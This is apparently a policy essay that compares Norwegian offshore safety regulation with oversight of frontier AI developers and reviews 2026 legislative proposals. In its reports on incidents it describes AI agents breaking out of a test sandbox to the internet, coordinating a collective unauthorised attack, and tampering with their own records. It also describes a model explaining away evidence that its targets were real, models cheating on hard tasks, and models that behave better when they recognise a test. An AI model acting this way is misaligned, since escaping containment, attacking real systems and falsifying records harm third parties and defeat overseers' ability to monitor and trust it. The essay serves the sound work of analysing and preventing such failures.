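| Models that cheat when a task is too hard | AI researchers, for about a decade | Known in the industry |
| Agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet | An OpenAI team in May, and responders in June | Known in the company, but not to the leaders who restarted the test |
| Weak monitoring of tests | Two OpenAI employees and the executives they told | Known in the company, but not acted on |
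| Particular flaws in the software around the sandbox | Apparently nobody | Unknown to everyone |
| Hundreds of agents pooling their work on an attack | Nobody had seen it on this scale | Largely unknown to everyone |
| An open connection in a partner's test | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular | A familiar kind of error that nobody had checked for |
| A model explaining away signs that its targets were real | Anthropic, in milder forms | Known in the company, but not at this severity |

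The collective attack is the best candidate for a new hazard. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. But its staff had seen the message board in May, and someone who asked how agents might use it could have partly predicted the attack. The individual software flaws were unknown, but security engineers routinely assume that such flaws exist.

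Anthropic's pre-release tests show the risk of relying on a list of hazards. They covered biased reasoning and recklessness, but the company had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

### The pattern offshore, and where it breaks down

Both developers relied on a barrier whose condition they had not verified well enough, much as Statoil relied on a damaged casing on Gullfaks C. OpenAI's barriers were also not independent. The package service was a route to both the internet and the other agents, so a weakness in it undermined two kinds of isolation, as the damaged casing undermined the well barriers that shared it.

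Warnings also failed to reach the people making the decision. On Snorre A, a supervisor's question went to the engineer who had written the programme, and the engineer gave the wrong answer. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue, and a week later the company's leaders did not know what the responders had found.

The evidence of schedule pressure at OpenAI is the executives' reported reply to the two employees. At Anthropic, teams produced training environments in the spring faster than the company could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' flags as false positives. But Anthropic stopped all changes to those environments for about a month in April, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents.

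Some differences make the AI cases harder. Gas follows whatever path is open, but it doesn't study a repair and try another method. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet a day after testing resumed. They also had many chances. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap. If a developer runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

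1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

and if the agents can communicate, one success may be enough for all of them. A barrier that holds in a hundred trial runs could therefore still be inadequate for the real test.

The AI incidents also took longer to detect. Workers on Snorre A knew about the gas within hours, whereas OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

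Investigators of AI incidents have a transcript of nearly every step, often with the model's reasoning, and they can rerun an incident from the middle with one fact changed, which no one can do with a well accident. But a model's stated reasons may be wrong, and some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, one type missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

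### Who may investigate?

The developers acted quickly and were self-critical in places. Anthropic published its first findings a week after it began investigating, and later corrected them. OpenAI disclosed missed alerts that an outsider might never have found. Company engineers already know their own systems, which an agency without specialists could have taken months to learn.

The weakness is that the company decides what to look at and what to publish. Statoil did not choose PSA's questions after Snorre A, but METR needed OpenAI's agreement on scope and access.

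Anthropic has offered METR broader terms for its four incidents. METR will have eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees will be allowed to share confidential information. But outside reviews that depend on a company's consent have had mixed results, even at one company. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of part of its risk report but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. It said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October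 2026* (2026) could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing, but readers cannot check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

Public officials can demand more disclosure. According to CyberScoop, fifteen American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's went further by issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for information that does not depend on the company's goodwill. But attorneys general mainly look for breaches of the law, and employees who fear a lawsuit may say less about their mistakes. It is also unclear how far the European Commission's new powers over models on the market apply to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

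A public accident investigator would have the power to obtain records and a duty to explain the causes. It could have asked why the June alert did not stop the test, a question METR's agreement did not cover. It would need people as skilled as METR's, and it might have to keep some technical details secret because a full account could help attackers.

### The dismissals and the value of dissent

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was the former co-leader of the safety-case programme. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it dismissed them for a breach of trust over sensitive information, not in response to safety concerns.

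Korbak, Balesni and Wang dispute this. Korbak says he followed the policies as they stood while OpenAI was still working out rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been discussing with other companies how to keep models' reasoning readable, and says senior people knew about this work and supported it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for that access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident after the IT staff failed to act, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

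Outsiders cannot judge these accounts without the records behind them. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets, especially during a security incident, and a developer that fears leaks will probably let in fewer investigators. But even if OpenAI was right, employees who don't know which conversations with METR are safe may avoid useful ones. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

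A regulator that relies on company reports can't see what the writers left out, and often has to learn it from someone inside the company. On the Goliat platform, workers' reports of concern helped prompt the audit that led to the shutdown. Norwegian safety delegates can also halt dangerous work themselves, a power that the two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives apparently did not have.

Employees can also resign and speak publicly, as David Robinson did shortly before the dismissals. Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wants AI companies to adopt the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's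 mistake cannot cause a disaster. His criticism fits OpenAI's conduct in early July, when it repaired the gaps its agents had found and restarted the test without looking hard enough for others.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of its model Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests.

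## Which offshore lessons carry over to AI developers

Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, says its approach depends on competent companies, employees with a real voice, and a good deal of trust. The frontier AI industry has competent companies but little employee voice or trust. Measures that work on Norwegian platforms may therefore fail at AI companies, and measures that Norway treats as backups may be essential for AI companies.

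### Knowledge, standards and access

Drillers understand how a well blows out and can calculate the pressures, and a reviewer can check their calculations. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, reports that AI researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. AI safety cases should therefore depend less on a list of known dangers and more on protections that work against unlisted ones, such as isolating a model with a wide safety margin.

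AI also lacks settled technical standards. An inspector in Norway can check a well against the standard D-010. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, they used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. An inspector has little to check when a goal has no standard beneath it. Until AI has standards worth citing, its regulators need to write a few specific rules themselves.

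Havtil employs well specialists and can send them to any platform. Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical expertise, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident, and no one has to act when its assessment differs from the company's.

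Other governments may struggle to match even its expertise. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. The few experts also change employers. In November, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), its advice on California's AI law. By then, one of the paper's writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the state office that receives developers' risk summaries.

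AI regulators could check a company's claims more thoroughly than a Havtil inspector can in a few days on a platform, because developers can keep a transcript of nearly everything a model does. To do this, regulators would need a legal right to read the transcripts, which most of them lack.

### Workers, licences and rivals

Norwegian safety delegates can halt dangerous work, and the law protects them when they do. Employees of AI companies have much weaker protection. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A resignation may alert the public, but it also removes someone who might have noticed the next problem. Unless the law changes, AI regulators will hear less from people inside companies than Havtil does.

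Norway also decides who may drill on its shelf, and an oil field can't move abroad. Developers in the United States and Britain need no licence to train a model. The EU can order a model off its market, but most advanced models come from American and Chinese companies, which the Commons committee notes are outside British jurisdiction. A country without a frontier developer can block a model's sale but not its training. Withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so any check on it has to come before release.

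Competition also gives AI developers a stronger reason than offshore operators to avoid delay. An operator that delays a well doesn't lose the oil to a rival, but a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

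Anthropic's waiting period illustrates the pressure. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company now waits 14 days before a new model may help to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly indicates how much longer a company might wait if its rivals had to wait too. Safety rules that delay development should therefore apply to every frontier developer at once.

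Norwegian fields often have several owners, which also helps. Statoil owned part of Goliat, so it had its own money at risk when it reviewed Eni's work. AI developers rarely have a partner with both the technical knowledge and the right to review their work.

### How often the system changes

A British operator must review its offshore safety case at least every five years. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026), AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' code. On the British timetable, several generations of models would come and go between reviews of an AI safety case. Because a fixed interval suits AI much less well than offshore installations, regulators should tie AI reviews to changes in the system instead.

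Unapproved changes are easier to prevent in software than on a drilling rig, where a crew can change a procedure in a short conversation that leaves no record. An AI developer can program its computers to refuse any job whose settings differ from the approved ones.

### A model that recognises the test

A blowout preventer works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. People may behave better during an audit, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may behave differently in tests without its developer intending it or knowing.

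Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of ordinary tasks, recognises a fraction q of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers will then see

observed rate = (1 − q) × r

With invented values of 2 per cent for r and 90 per cent for q, they see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Clean results lose value in the same proportion. By the rule of three, the upper bound on r after n tests without misbehaviour is about

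3 / (n × (1 − q))

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.1 per cent if the model never recognises a test and 1 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests provides evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Developers can't easily measure the share of tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without writing that down.

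A model can also be dangerous when it mistakes real systems for a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems after explaining away evidence that they were real. Besides test results, a safety case for a capable model therefore needs isolation that works whatever the model believes, and monitoring of the model's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

### Seven measures worth copying

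The lesson with the best offshore support is to reopen the safety argument when the plan changes. Late changes weakened the protection at Macondo, on Snorre A and on Songa Endurance, and nobody properly assessed their effect. An AI developer could list the assumptions behind each approval and suspend the approval when a change affects one of them.

The strongest objection to fully reviewing every change is that there are too many. If a team makes 200 changes a week and a full review takes two working days, reviewing them all would take 80 full-time reviewers. Four would be enough if software picked out the 5 per cent of changes that add a tool, open a connection or remove a safeguard, and only those were reviewed in full. The software should sort changes by type, not by how dangerous they look, because the Snorre A planners did not think their change was dangerous.

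Someone outside the project should also try to refute the argument before work starts. Statoil cancelled its review on Snorre A, and the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports it had not read, so the reviewer needs time to do the work and the power to withhold approval. OpenAI's dissent reports come from another team in the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties assess developers' safety and security practices.

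But outsiders have to be paid, which can create a conflict of interest. Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities got top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. A regulator could also choose the challenger and charge the developer for the work. That would be stricter than British offshore practice, where the operator chooses the verifier.

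Physical checks cost less and can find problems that documents miss. On the Goliat platform, Eni recorded unfinished work as finished, and auditors from Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found more breaches when they inspected the equipment as well as the documents. An AI examiner could try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, set off an alarm at 3 a.m. and time the response, or order a shutdown and see whether the model stops as quickly as the company promised. Nobody can inspect a model's honesty this way, so these checks are much better at supporting a claim that restrictions will hold than a claim that the model will behave well without them.

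Staff need a protected way to report problems that the safety documents leave out. Workers' reports helped prompt the audit that led to Goliat's shutdown. At OpenAI, two employees warned executives about weak monitoring but did not get the tests delayed. Developers could let employees elect safety delegates with the power to halt a test, and the law could protect confidential reports to a regulator.

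Such reports could expose dangerous technical secrets, and companies will object to them for that reason, but the secrets would be safer with a regulator that has secure systems than with a newspaper, which may be the alternative. Deciding when a delegate should act is harder. People offshore can often see or smell the danger, but a risky AI test looks like any other job on a screen. The delegate would therefore need definite grounds for halting a test, such as a sandbox that nobody has checked since its last change.

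A public body should investigate after an incident. PSA chose its own questions about Snorre A, while METR had to agree its questions with OpenAI. The US Chemical Safety Board is a useful example because it investigates accidents but does not issue fines, so witnesses have less reason to keep quiet. An AI investigator would first have to learn that an incident had happened. Lehane writes that OpenAI supports a duty to promptly notify organisations in writing when a model has entered their protected systems without permission and has gained material access or done damage. The best objection is that a full report could help attackers, so investigators would have to leave out some technical details.

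Someone also needs the power to stop work. Eni had left electrical faults uncorrected for years, but fixed the main problems within about two months once PSA kept Goliat shut. For AI, the equivalent would be an order to halt a test, a training run or the use of a released model.

A government could abuse the power to halt a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, argues that courts should apply a meaningful standard before a government can do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI mistakes are irreversible, so the government should halt the model first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. He thinks the US government has already halted one Anthropic model, Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. His example supports both positions,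 because it shows that officials can use this power clumsily and that they may use it without a proper procedure if no law provides one.

Finally, regulators should put a short list of fixed rules beneath the goals. On Snorre A, a rule that compared two pressures could have stopped the job without anyone having to imagine the accident. The 2026 incidents suggest a list like this:

1. Keep tests of dangerous abilities off the live internet when the model's usual safeguards are off.
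2. Check the isolation from inside the sandbox on the day of the test.
3. Have someone watch the test live, with the power to stop it.
4. Do not let two barriers depend on the same service.

Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers much of this kind of security basic hygiene and supports concrete requirements. However, the list may mostly prevent repeats of last summer's accidents, and a company may stop thinking about risk once it has followed the list. The developer should therefore keep a wider duty to reduce risk, as Norwegian operators do. Some research may also need a live connection, so the first rule should allow exceptions that a regulator approves in advance.

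### A tool added two days before the test

Suppose a developer wants to measure how well a new model can break into computers. It switches off the usual safeguards and writes a safety case for the test. The top claim is that the test can't harm anyone outside the company, and three claims support it:

- **A.** The model can't reach the internet. The evidence is a scan of the sandbox's network on 1 March.
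- **B.** Monitors will catch dangerous actions and staff will stop the test within minutes. The evidence is a successful drill.
- **C.** The tasks name only fictional targets. The evidence is a list of the tasks.

An outside reviewer approves the case on 3 March, and the team schedules the test for 10 March. On 8 March, agents in a trial run keep failing because they have no software manuals. An engineer adds a tool that fetches documents for them. The tool runs on another company server, which can reach the internet. The engineer thinks of the tool as a library rather than a network connection.

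The text of the safety case has not changed since the reviewer approved it. Claim A is now false, although the scan was accurate and the sandbox still has no connection of its own. Claim B is weaker, because the drill didn't cover the new tool. Claim C is still true but offers little protection, since a model with internet access may find a real company that shares a fictional target's name.

| Measure | What happens | Does it catch the problem? |
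|---|---|---|
| Reassessment | Software compares the test's tools with the approved list and blocks the start | Yes, on 8 March |
| Outside challenger | The reviewer approved the old plan on 3 March | Only if the change brings the reviewer back |
| Physical check | On 10 March a tester tries to load an outside page through every tool | Yes |
| Protected reporting | A colleague who knows how the tool works warns the safety delegate | Perhaps |
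| Rule against live internet | The engineer has to ask whether the tool breaks it | Perhaps, if the engineer sees it as a connection |
| Power to stop | Staff halt the test after an alert | Probably only after the model has got out |
| Outside investigation | Investigators reconstruct the change afterwards | Only in time for the next test |

The automatic comparison and the check on the day work best because neither requires anyone to predict what the model would do with a connection. They also fail in different ways. If the engineer had altered a tool that was already on the list, the comparison might have found nothing, but the tester would still have loaded the outside page. The tester has to use the tools, however, because the route out runs through another server and repeating the network scan of 1 March would miss it again.

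### What the proposals of late 2026 include

The Commons committee's report of 18 November identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of progress. Amodei still opposes a pause. Six weeks earlier, Politico had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

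| Measure | Commons committee's ten gaps | Amodei's five principles | Anthropic's draft bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment after a change | Not listed separately | Assessment when training or internal use starts | Periodic evaluations |
| Outside challenger | Independent verification of safety claims | Embedded evaluators, plus testing by agencies or licensed third parties | Independent evaluators, who certify themselves |
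| Checks of real safeguards | Legal access to models and enforceable containment | Evaluators check that safety practices work as described | Evaluators assess models and practices |
| Protected reporting | Listed | Not one of the five | Left to the states |
| Outside investigation | Mandatory incident reports, but no investigator listed | Disclosure of serious incidents | No investigator mentioned |
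| Power to stop | Listed, for deployment | Covers releases and training runs | Through a federal court |
| Fixed rules | Risk thresholds and containment | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Security and containment provisions |

Reassessment after a late change is the lesson with the strongest offshore evidence, but it gets the least attention. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei's plan would require an assessment when a developer starts training a model or using it internally. In the invented test, the developer would have completed that assessment before the engineer added the tool. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by making an approval lapse when one of its stated assumptions changes.

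The committee also recommends considering a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Like the Norwegian duty to reduce risk, this duty could cover hazards that no rule mentions. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, so developers would no longer set their own limits.

Amodei's outline goes furthest on stopping work, because it would let a public agency block a training run if a model was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. Giving an agency this power would partly answer an earlier criticism in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Amodei had compared METR's work inside Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

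### The argument over Anthropic's bill

Anthropic's draft would limit government power much more tightly. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. PSA kept Goliat shut over faulty electrical equipment without having to show that an explosion was imminent, but it might have had to wait under a test like Anthropic's.

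The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics object that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use, as reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

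Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, because it sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Rating agencies had the same problem. Banning payment by result doesn't solve it, because evaluators who want to be rehired still have a reason to be lenient.

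The draft would override some state laws on frontier AI without giving the Commerce Department power to set stricter standards later. But Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Cimino answered that the draft turned proposals from June into legal language and left out newer ideas. He said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and that Anthropic took its damage thresholds from Californian law. The company promised revisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The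 essay is closer to what the critics wanted on both points, but Congress has to vote on the text of a bill.

### Trust in California and at the White House

Carnegie's advice concerns SB 53, a Californian law already in force. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and her co-authors call this approach "trust but verify" and think it suits a technology that changes too fast for anyone to write good detailed rules yet, since the disclosures will show what later rules should contain. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

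This is close to Norway's approach, so Goliat is a relevant warning. PSA had trust, information and legal powers, and still accepted Eni's letters without checking the platform. California's powers are much weaker. Implementing SB 53 better can improve the reports, but it can't give the state powers that aren't in the law.

The White House and leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as voluntary and as setting out a path towards self-regulation. He considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. A voluntary document can encourage developers to reassess changes or invite challengers, but it can't give employees legal protection, compel a company to hand records to an investigator,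 or force an unwilling company to stop.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI capabilities on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

### Capture and cost

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic's proposals have been received coolly outside the company. One reason is the fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns can't be aligned with his company's interests, and that the industry won't reliably restrain itself. Hashim sees the same conflict in the draft bill. These critics fear rules that are too weak, but large companies can also benefit from strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

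Suppose a full programme of outside review costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million, about the size at which SB 53's main duties begin. Lehane would limit the requirements to a few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. This would protect small companies, but a new competitor would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival. A regulator could reduce that burden by charging developers in proportion to their revenue while giving every company the same checks.

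Capture can also happen after a law passes, when examiners come to depend on the companies they examine. For example, the Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2008 and 2010 that some MMS staff had accepted gifts from oil companies they dealt with. The movement of staff between AI companies, think tanks and government makes capture a reasonable worry for AI too. Fixed rules and published findings help because outsiders can see when an examiner has ignored them. That is another reason to put some specific requirements beneath the goals, even if the developer still writes most of the safety argument.

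Some checks take only minutes, such as comparing a list of tools or trying a connection, whereas resident evaluators and long waiting periods are expensive. Legislators who doubt the larger risks could still support the quick checks, since the 2026 incidents have already shown a need for them.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may improve the prospects for a federal law. Any bill would normally still need the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.
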